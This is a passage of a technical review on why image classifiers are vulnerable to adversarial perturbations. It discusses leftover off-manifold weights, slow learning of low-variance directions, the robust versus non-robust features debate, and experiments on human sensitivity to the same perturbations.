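The last column is the manifold's dimension divided by the input dimension, which is the share one would expect if a network responded equally strongly, on average, to every direction. The measured shares match it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while for MNIST the on-manifold share was larger than expected. These numbers fit a simpler explanation, in which networks respond about as strongly to useless directions as to useful ones, and the useless ones have a larger total effect because there are far more of them. They don't show that networks develop especially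 steep responses off the manifold, which is one of the model's two main claims.

The autoencoder also only roughly approximates the true manifold. Its CIFAR-10 version covered only planes and cars, and Shamir and colleagues report that its rebuilt images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, about 26 times the size of the attacks. The evidence that the decision boundary clings to the manifold is also mixed. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training began.

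### Weights that training never corrects

In 2023, Melamed and colleagues turned part of this picture into a theorem. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the label. Neuron $i$ is *active* for an input $x$ if $w_i \cdot x \geq 0$. The entries of each $w_i$ start as independent normal random numbers with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Each $u_i$ is randomly set to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed, while gradient descent trains the $w_i$. The training data lies exactly in a subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ unused directions. $P$ can contain any number of training points in any arrangement.

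Take any input $x_0$ in $P$ for which $k$ neurons are active. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the network's gradient that is perpendicular to the data has length

$$\left\| \Pi_{P^\perp} \nabla N(x_0) \right\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

The proof uses the same observation as the black corners. Each correction to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, which all lie in $P$, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its random starting value. Which neurons are active at $x_0$ depends only on the parts inside $P$, so it is independent of the perpendicular parts. The perpendicular gradient is the sum of $k$ of these perpendicular parts, each multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Each of its $\ell$ entries therefore has variance $k/(md)$, and its squared length averages $k\ell/(md)$. A standard result on sums of squared normal variables shows that the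 squared length rarely falls below half its average, which gives the 2 in the bound.

CIFAR-10 images have $d = 3{,}072$. If half of the neurons are active, the bound on the gradient is about 0.49 with 3,000 unused directions and 0.09 with 100. At a gradient of 0.49, a change of length 1 in the most damaging unused direction moves the output by about 0.49, as long as the same neurons stay active. A change of the same length in a random unused direction typically moves it by about 0.009. More training data of the same kind does not change the bound, because that data also lies in $P$.

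A steep gradient does not guarantee that a small change can flip the label, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that one can. Their perturbation moves the input along the leftover weights of neurons that push the output away from the current label, and opposite to the leftover weights of neurons that push the output toward it. Only the sign and length of the perturbation depend on the input, so one pattern can fool the network on every input. But the proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which permits at most eight neurons when 3,000 of 3,072 directions are unused. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the current label, the bound is about 46 times the network's output, while an all-white CIFAR-10 image has a length of only 55. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on $\ell$ as a limitation of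 their technique, and the gradient bound does not need it.

If leftover weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues show that reducing the standard deviation of the starting weights from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ limits the perpendicular gradient to $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Penalizing the squared size of the weights has the same effect more gradually, because each step multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00005, the leftover weights take about 87,000 steps to shrink to the size they would have had with the smaller start.

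Another experiment varied the starting weights of a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 of the 784 dimensions. As the first layer's starting weights shrank, fooling the network took larger changes, both for attacks perpendicular to the data and for unrestricted ones. Attacks within the 32 dimensions remained about as effective.

Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. On a curved manifold, a direction that is off-manifold at one image may run along the manifold at another, so training on the second image corrects weights that matter at the first. Natural images probably also vary at least a little in almost every direction. In CIFAR-10, the 2,974 principal components beyond the leading 98 together account for 10% of the variance. In real training, then, few weights keep exactly their initial values, but many of the corrections are very small.

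### Directions that networks learn slowly

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies these small corrections. It uses "on-manifold" for high-variance directions and "off-manifold" for low-variance directions, which may still carry information about the label. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024), instead treated fragility as a consequence of the gap between intrinsic and input dimension, and proved for two-layer networks that the gap doesn't harm generalization.

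Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction. The training loss (the penalty for errors) curves most sharply along high-variance directions, and steps that are too large there make training unstable. The same step is then far too small for low-variance directions. Mathematicians call such a problem *ill-conditioned*. For logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks, the number of steps needed to bring the weights within $\delta$ of their best values grows as

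$$\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ on the manifold}, \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ off the manifold}$$

where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations in the two kinds of direction. If the data spreads a tenth as far off the manifold as along it, learning takes about 100 times as many steps. In a 32-pixel-wide image that follows the $1/f^2$ law, the finest horizontal waves have 1/256 of the variance of the coarsest, so a linear model would need about 256 times as many steps to learn them.

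Slow learning does no harm if the high-variance directions are enough to separate the classes. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), uses birds and insects to illustrate what happens when they aren't. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak distinguishes the hummingbird from these insects. A classifier that has learned about wings but only partly about beaks may still label every example correctly, with a boundary that passes very close to some of them. Its loss is near zero, so training appears to be finished.

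If this is right, ordinary networks should become more robust when training continues long after their accuracy has stopped improving. *Second-order* methods, which adjust the step in each direction to the curvature of the loss, should speed this up. Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for 1,000 passes through the data, without adversarial examples. The loss was near zero after about 10 passes, but robust accuracy kept rising. It rose faster with KFAC, a second-order method, and reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.3. An earlier study had measured 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network at that limit. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a first-order method gave about 60% robust accuracy at 8/255. Haldar and colleagues compare this with 0% for ordinary networks and 47% for an adversarially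 trained one.

These figures are surprisingly high, and they may be too high. Haldar and colleagues measured them with PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. Melamed and colleagues note that this gradient shrinks exponentially as the network's output grows. After thousands of passes, a network may be so confident that PGD has almost no gradient to follow, and the attack can then fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Attacks that don't depend on the loss would show whether this happened. Until then, the 60% is best read as an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower.

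A further complication is batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values to a standard average and spread for each batch of training images. When Haldar and colleagues added it to their networks, longer training no longer improved robustness. They attribute this to batch-normalized networks tending to make the distances between training points and the boundary equal, whereas ordinary networks tend to maximize the smallest distance. If so, slow learning can't be the main reason for the fragility of the many image networks that use batch normalization, because they would remain fragile however long they were trained.

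Learning low-variance directions faster helps only if those directions contain real information about the class. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, which removes the ill-conditioning much as a second-order method does. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but changes of about $10^{-18}$ could fool it. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling amplified this until it dominated the weights.

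Even a direction that carries real information about the class gives limited protection against an attacker. If two equally common classes have averages a distance $a$ apart along some direction, that separation alone contributes $a^2/4$ to the variance along it. A direction with total standard deviation $\sigma$ can therefore separate the averages by at most $2\sigma$, and a change of $\sigma$ is enough to move an input from one average to the midpoint. Many such directions together can protect against an attacker whose changes are limited in Euclidean length, but an attacker with an L∞ limit can change every pixel at once.

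The two accounts also suggest different remedies. The weights along unused directions should shrink to zero if they are leftovers that carry no information, but should grow to their proper values if the network is only slow to learn useful low-variance directions. Adversarial training could do either, and researchers describe its effect differently. Shamir and colleagues think it deepens the dimples and leaves the boundary otherwise much the same. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the tilt along low-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues point out that perturbed training images vary more in those directions than natural images do, so gradient descent learns the weights there faster.

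### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) showed in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that a change can keep an image natural and still fool a good network, so fragility does not come only from off-manifold directions. They call a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ of an image with label $y$ an on-manifold adversarial example if the network gives it another label but $y$ is still its most probable true label under the data distribution. The condition on the true label excludes changes that turn a 5 into a 6.

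To know the manifold exactly, they generated one of their datasets with a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them by random amounts. After an ordinary attack, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the program settings that gave the picture closest to the attacked one. The search nearly always led back to the original picture, so the attack had moved the picture almost exactly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on handwritten characters, using a rougher approximation of the manifold. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random direction in a 784-dimensional space is also nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold.

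To find on-manifold examples, Stutz and colleagues changed the settings of the program that generates the images instead of changing the pixels directly. For real images, they used a generator trained on a single class, so that changing its settings should not change the label. These attacks were considerably harder to carry out, but they succeeded with changes that made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

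Stutz and colleagues reply that on-manifold examples are ordinary generalization errors, in which the network mislabels an image that the data distribution could produce. To test this, they trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. Networks that generalized better were also more robust on the manifold, while robustness to ordinary attacks did not depend on the amount of training data. The few-dimensions account predicts this difference, because new natural images fill gaps on the manifold but add no variation off it. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues likewise report that training with off-manifold adversarial examples improves robustness, while training with on-manifold ones improves generalization.

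The reply shows that two kinds of error exist, but not how much each contributes. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) studies that question. The distances Shamir and colleagues measured partly answer it. On CIFAR-10, on-manifold attacks needed an average change of 1.87, almost four times the usual L2 limit of 0.5, while off-manifold attacks needed 0.305. Most failures within the usual limit should therefore be off-manifold, if the autoencoder represents natural images accurately enough.

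Larger and newer models show a related effect inside the network. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent images and text in one shared space. The internal vectors of attacked images were on average farther from those of clean images than the clean ones were from each other, and simple distance measures detected the attacks reliably. These distances don't show whether leftover weights, slow learning or something else lets the attacker move the vectors that far.

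### Why removing dimensions does not bring robustness

Haldar and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which projecting images onto their leading principal components before training did not produce the expected robustness. The projection discards unused directions, so an attacker's changes in those directions have no effect, and it should help if they are the problem. Its failure was one of the reasons Haldar and colleagues looked beyond redundant dimensions.

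They argue that projection doesn't automatically produce robustness because the remaining directions still have very different variances, so training is still ill-conditioned. If the discarded directions also helped separate the classes, the network has less information for telling them apart. This explanation implies that long training or a second-order method should produce robustness after projection, and that experiment would test it fairly directly.

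Curvature is another possible explanation. The 98 leading components of CIFAR-10 form a flat space, but the data may lie on a curved surface within it of perhaps 20 dimensions. At each image, 78 of the 98 directions would then still be off-manifold. The gradient bound depends on the ratio of unused directions to all directions, which falls only from 3,000/3,072 to 78/98. With half of the neurons active, the bound would fall from 0.49 to 0.45. This suggests that removing 97% of the dimensions might barely change the response to off-manifold directions, though the calculation assumes that the theorem carries over to curved surfaces, which nobody has proved.

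Perturbations designed for one network often transfer to another, which is harder for the leftover-weights account to explain. Shamir and colleagues name this as their main open problem. Two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated responses to the unused directions. If there are 3,000 such directions, a change designed for one network should affect the other about as much as random noise of the same length, or roughly 1/55 as much as a change designed for that other network.

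The slow-learning account does better here, because variances are a property of the data, so networks trained on the same kind of images should be slow to learn the same directions. But for transfer, the networks must not only share weak directions but also link the same way along each direction to the same label. Random leftovers would not produce that match, but it would follow if the directions help to predict the label.

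## Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because the weak directions help to predict the label. If they are right, a network is fragile partly because it has learned its task well, using evidence that people overlook.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function $f$ that turns an input into a number a *feature*. They scale it so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

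$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

which means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A *useful non-robust feature* is clearly useful on natural data but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

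Their Gaussian model shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose every input has two values, one coarse and one faint. Inputs of class $+1$ average $(1, 0.1)$ and inputs of class $-1$ average $(-1, -0.1)$. Within each class, the values are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the coarse value and 0.02 for the faint one.

The sign of the coarse value gives the right class 84% of the time, because each class average is one standard deviation from zero. The sign of the faint value is wrong only about three times in ten million, because its class averages are five standard deviations from zero. But a shift of 0.2 turns an average of $0.1$ into $-0.1$, which makes the sign almost always wrong. Under the definitions, the usefulness of the coarse value falls from 0.71 to 0.57 when an attacker can shift it by 0.2. The usefulness of the faint value falls from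 0.98 to $-0.98$ under the same shift.

The most accurate classifier weights each value by its class average divided by its variance, which gives the coarse value a weight of 1 and the faint value a weight of 250. This classifier is almost never wrong on natural inputs, but it is right only about once in a million times when an attacker shifts the faint value by 0.2. A classifier that uses only the coarse value is right on 84% of natural inputs and 79% of inputs shifted by 0.2.

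The faint value is the sturdier clue when changes are measured in standard deviations, since reversing it takes a shift of ten standard deviations and reversing the coarse value takes only two. It is fragile only when changes are measured by Euclidean length, and nothing in the data makes it a worse clue. This is why Ilyas and colleagues describe fragility as a human-centred phenomenon. The leftover-weights account also concerns directions in which the data varies little, but those directions carry no information about the label. Here, the faint value is so informative because it varies little within each class.

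They also worked out what adversarial training does in this model. For small enough limits on the attacker, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, the classifier still learns the correct averages but replaces the true covariance $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker's limit grows. The classifier acts as if every value were noisier than it is, and the faint value is affected most. With $\lambda = 10$ in the example, the faint value's weight falls from 250 times the coarse value's weight to 1.1 times. Accuracy is then 87% on natural inputs and 79% under the worst change of length 0.2.

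### Removing the patterns from the training images

The coarse and faint features of a real image are mixed together in its pixels, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. To build a *robustified* version of CIFAR-10, they described each image by the values in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they picked a second one at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its description closely matched that of the first. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label.

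The features that the robust network uses should then match the label. Any other pattern comes from the randomly chosen starting image, so it should be unrelated to the label and give a new network nothing to learn. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network providing the descriptions. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set and tested them on the original test images, with these results at two L2 limits:

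| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control, made with an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control shows that rebuilding the images does not itself produce robustness. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design from the one used to make the images, so the images did not simply encode one network's weights.

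But robustness was far below what adversarial training achieves. Part of the loss came from switching from robustified to original images. In a closely related run, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 was 77% on the robustified training images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on the original test images.

### Training on the patterns alone

Robustified images show what happens when the fragile patterns are mostly gone. Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, and built a training set in which only those patterns should point to the right answer:

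1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Change the image by at most 0.5 in L2 so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the changed image with the target class as its label, and train a new network on the whole set.

They chose the targets in two ways. In *random relabelling*, the target has nothing to do with the original class. In *shifted relabelling*, it is always the next class in the list, so birds become "cats" and cats become "deer". To a person, almost all of the random labels and all of the shifted labels are wrong.

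Nevertheless, the new networks did well on ordinary test images with their ordinary labels. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, accuracy was 63.3% after random relabelling and 43.7% after shifted relabelling. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on a separately collected test set, so it is unlikely that they had only learned quirks of the standard test set.

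Shifted relabelling is the harsher test because every training image labelled "cat" visibly shows a bird. A network that relied on visible content would learn to label birds as cats and cats as deer, so it would score badly on the real labels and well on the shifted ones. The trained network scored 43.7% on the real labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. When a robust network guided the changes to the images instead, the scores were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small changes that fool a robust network are hard to find, so those images contained little except their visible content.

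Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. They also trained the same designs on the original images and tested them with attacks made on the ResNet-50. These attacks more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the shifted set. This is what one would expect if attacks made on one network fool others because the networks have learned the same fragile patterns.

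### Could the relabelled images have taught something else?

A small perturbation can change a robust feature just enough to make it weakly predictive of a new label. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1 toward a randomly assigned label. Half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack and $+0.1$ after it. For images labelled "dog", it averages $-0.1$ after the attack. A network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this difference in averages alone.

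Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten linear features that were provably robust at an L2 limit of 0.25. After random relabelling, the classifier reached 23.5% on the original test images, so a substantial part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak more. After shifted relabelling, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. In the cat and dog example, swapping the labels leaves images labelled "cat" with an average of $-0.9$, so the robust feature still points to the wrong class. The shifted result of 43.7% is therefore the better evidence.

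Goh raised a separate problem with the definition in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A feature can count as useful and non-robust because it mixes a robust clue with a useless one. For instance, the Gaussian example could include a third value with an average of 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.001, and a feature could equal the coarse value plus 100 times this third value. The added term makes almost no difference on natural inputs, but shifting the third value by 0.02 moves the feature by 2, enough to reverse its sign, although the third value contains no information about the class. A large weight left over from training would have this effect. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data.

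The objection to the definition is sound, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that a better definition is needed, but the objection does not explain the shifted-label result. If the classifier's fragile features were all mixtures of this kind, an attack would change only the useless part. A network trained on the shifted set would then find only the visible content predictive and would give shifted answers. The experiment therefore distinguishes predictive patterns from leftover weights, which the definition does not do.

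Another worry is that the new network was copying the old one. In the published discussion of the paper, Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn a task from another network's mistaken labels. For instance, it can learn to recognize handwritten digits from pictures of clothing that the other network labelled as digits. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the relabelled images pass on what the original classifier had learned, but reply that this would not help on natural images unless the features passed on were good at predicting natural labels. The reply seems right, but it leaves open what form those features take inside the original network. Superposition, for example, might produce the same result without any separate hidden patterns in the images.

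### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no learnable pattern. He trained one target network and ten others of the same design, each from a different random start. At every step of the attack, he changed the image to push the target network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct one. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary attack. A newly trained network assigned the same images to the chosen wrong class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from the ordinary attack.

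He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of image. Networks trained on the non-transferring images scored 2.5% on the real labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so they had learned only the visible content. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial images scored 23.7% and 40.4%.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that perturbations that neither transfer nor contain anything a network can learn strengthen the link between transfer and learnable patterns. That is a fair reading of the 2.5% figure. They also say that networks trained on the shifted set rely more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. Their own figures of 43.7% and 16.2% support this, but the result depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's version, which used an L∞ attack, networks relied more on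 the visible patterns.

Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile direction. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. But when a network had trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, and its fragility here came from being forced to memorize the wrong labels.

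Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They trained four more networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from a different random start, and averaged their outputs into a single set of class probabilities $\tilde f$. For an image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the measure is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[JS\big(\tilde f(a),\, \tilde f(b)\big)\big]}$$

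where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the denominator, $a$ and $b$ are natural images, one from the original class and one from the class that the attack produced. A value near 1 means that the change matters to the other networks as much as a real change of class. A value near 0 means that it affects only the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases *adversarial bugs*.

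They checked the measure against the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes that engineers apply to training images. Networks learn to ignore these changes, so a pattern learned from data should survive them. At an L∞ limit of 16/255, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong target label 95.1% of the time after these changes. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Training on these non-transferring images also gave accuracy close to chance, 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary adversarial images.

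The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a value below 0.10, the loosest of the three thresholds Crawford and colleagues used to classify attacks as bugs. The middle column shows results for *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| L∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
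|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

So the weakest attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit flaws peculiar to that network, and attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 almost always alter patterns that other networks share. Sharpness-aware training reduces those flaws but leaves the shared patterns just as fragile. The smallest change that alters them averaged 0.013 per pixel value with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

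However, the 0.2% covers only what an ordinary attack finds. Nakkiran's attack produced non-transferring examples for nearly every image at the same limit. Most images therefore seem to be open to both kinds of attack, and removing the predictive patterns from the data would not be enough to make an ordinary network robust. The measure also counts anything that five networks of one design have in common as a feature of the data, including any flaw that comes from the design.

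### Why robustified images give so little robustness

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the robustified-image experiment with L∞ limits. At 3/255, replacing adversarial training with ordinary training on robustified images reduced robust accuracy from 83.2% to 42.2%. At 8/255, it fell from 61.6% to 2.0%, compared with 0.7% for a network trained on the original images. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell much less, from 87.8% to 84.5%. The claim that fragility is partly a property of the dataset therefore holds for small changes to the images, but at the usual limit of 8/255, robustifying the dataset adds almost no robustness.

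Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on robustified images had values below 0.10 on the measure, so most of them exploited patterns that such networks have in common rather than bugs. Crawford and colleagues then used one of these networks to make a second generation of robustified images. These looked like the random images they started from, not like the images whose labels they carried. The same happens when an ordinary network guides the procedure.

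Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, because robust features are partly made of them. A robust network may recognize a dog by combining many small cues, so an image that preserves the network's description of a dog also preserves those cues. An ordinary network trained on that image can then rely on only a few of them. If so, it may be impossible to filter fragile patterns out of a dataset completely, because whether a pattern is fragile depends on how a network combines it with others.

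### Patterns that other learning methods miss

We might expect a feature that really belongs to natural images to help with more than one kind of learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third method trains a diffusion model. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's descriptions of the images.

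They used robustified images and matching control images made with an ordinary network, and divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, robustified images gave at least 79% of the natural accuracy under every method. The control images, whose labels should depend only on non-robust features, gave as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, contrastive learning kept 78% of its accuracy with robustified images and 7% with control images. Ordinary training with labels kept 88% and 65%, respectively.

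Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and "not really useful". The results support the first claim better than the second. In the control images, the visible content comes from a random starting image and is unrelated to the label. Training without labels favors describing that visible content over a faint pattern, however well the pattern would predict the label. In the Gaussian example, the faint value predicts the class almost perfectly but accounts for only about half a percent of the total variance, so a network that learned to reconstruct its inputs could leave it out with little added error.

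Their finding about transfer is harder to dismiss. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. If any good learner would pick up the fragile patterns in the images, the training method should matter less. The training task evidently helps determine which of the available patterns a network uses.

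Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that is less likely than PGD to overestimate robustness, to test networks trained on robustified images. At an L2 limit of 0.5, a network trained with labels kept 18.9% robust accuracy, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, the lowest robust accuracy among the four methods was 0.23%.

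### Small parts of visible things

A fragile, or "non-robust", pattern could be a small piece of something that people do see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to details such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a detail predicts "dog" because it comes with the rest of the dog, but it means little to a person when an attacker adds it to a picture of a cat.

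To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should be useful, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should be. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than chance. With random relabelling, they scored 21% to 23% on robustified CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%. With shifted relabelling, which rules out leakage of robust features, they scored only 11% to 14%. The effect was clearer on the nine-class version of ImageNet, where classifiers trained with shifted labels scored 22% to 24%, about twice the chance level of 11%.

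These scores show that the two kinds of feature are connected, but not necessarily in the way Springer and colleagues suggest. The test assumes that robustified images contain only robust features, but Crawford and colleagues later found that they do not. A classifier could beat chance because some fragile patterns survived the procedure. But if those patterns survive because robust features are built from them, that is close to what Springer and colleagues meant.

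A second piece of evidence for the view that fragile patterns are parts of visible things does not rely on robustified images. If this view is right, a slightly robust network should draw on the parts that many networks share, and attacks on it should transfer well. Targeted attacks made on an ordinary network almost never produced the chosen label on other networks, but attacks made on a network with slight adversarial training, at an L2 limit of about 1/16, succeeded far more often. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) likewise argues that perturbations from ordinary attacks contain features that people can recognize.

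### Whether people respond to the perturbations

If networks and people learn from the same natural images, people might be slightly sensitive to these patterns too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, under conditions that make people prone to errors. They showed 38 people a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, covered it with a series of random patterns, and asked which of two classes it belonged to, such as cat or dog.

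The team made the perturbations by attacking ten image networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The changes were noticeable, at up to 32 of the 255 steps in each pixel value, but too small to change the answer of someone with time to look. As a control, the team turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture.

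People made more errors with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the difference in this experiment as 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with an effect size usually considered moderate (Cohen's d = 0.66). Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and asked them to choose between cat and dog. The perturbation influenced which wrong answer they chose, which would not happen if it only made the picture harder to see.

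With unlimited time, people still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial cat and dog pictures and 8.9% of the controls, but Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the perturbation may have hidden important parts of the animal. To address doubts about brief viewing and large perturbations, they ran three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, unlimited time and changes of only 2 to 16 steps. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. The pictures were otherwise identical, so only the perturbations could guide the choice.

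| Comparison | Bias towards the networks' answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Made more like its own class, against made less like it | 3 to 5 points |
| Made more like another class, against the same change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Made more like one other class, against made more like a third | 5 to 7 points |

A bias of 5 points means that people agreed with the networks 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. For individual pictures, it also correlated with the response of a network that was not used to make the perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues found that networks that rely more on shape match people better. They attribute the bias to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to.

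Experiments with more visible changes have given less consistent results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which wrong label a network had given to altered handwritten digits. They report that 89% of participants did better than chance, and that the group as a whole did better than chance on 73% of the images. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that such agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between images. It fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They suggest that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

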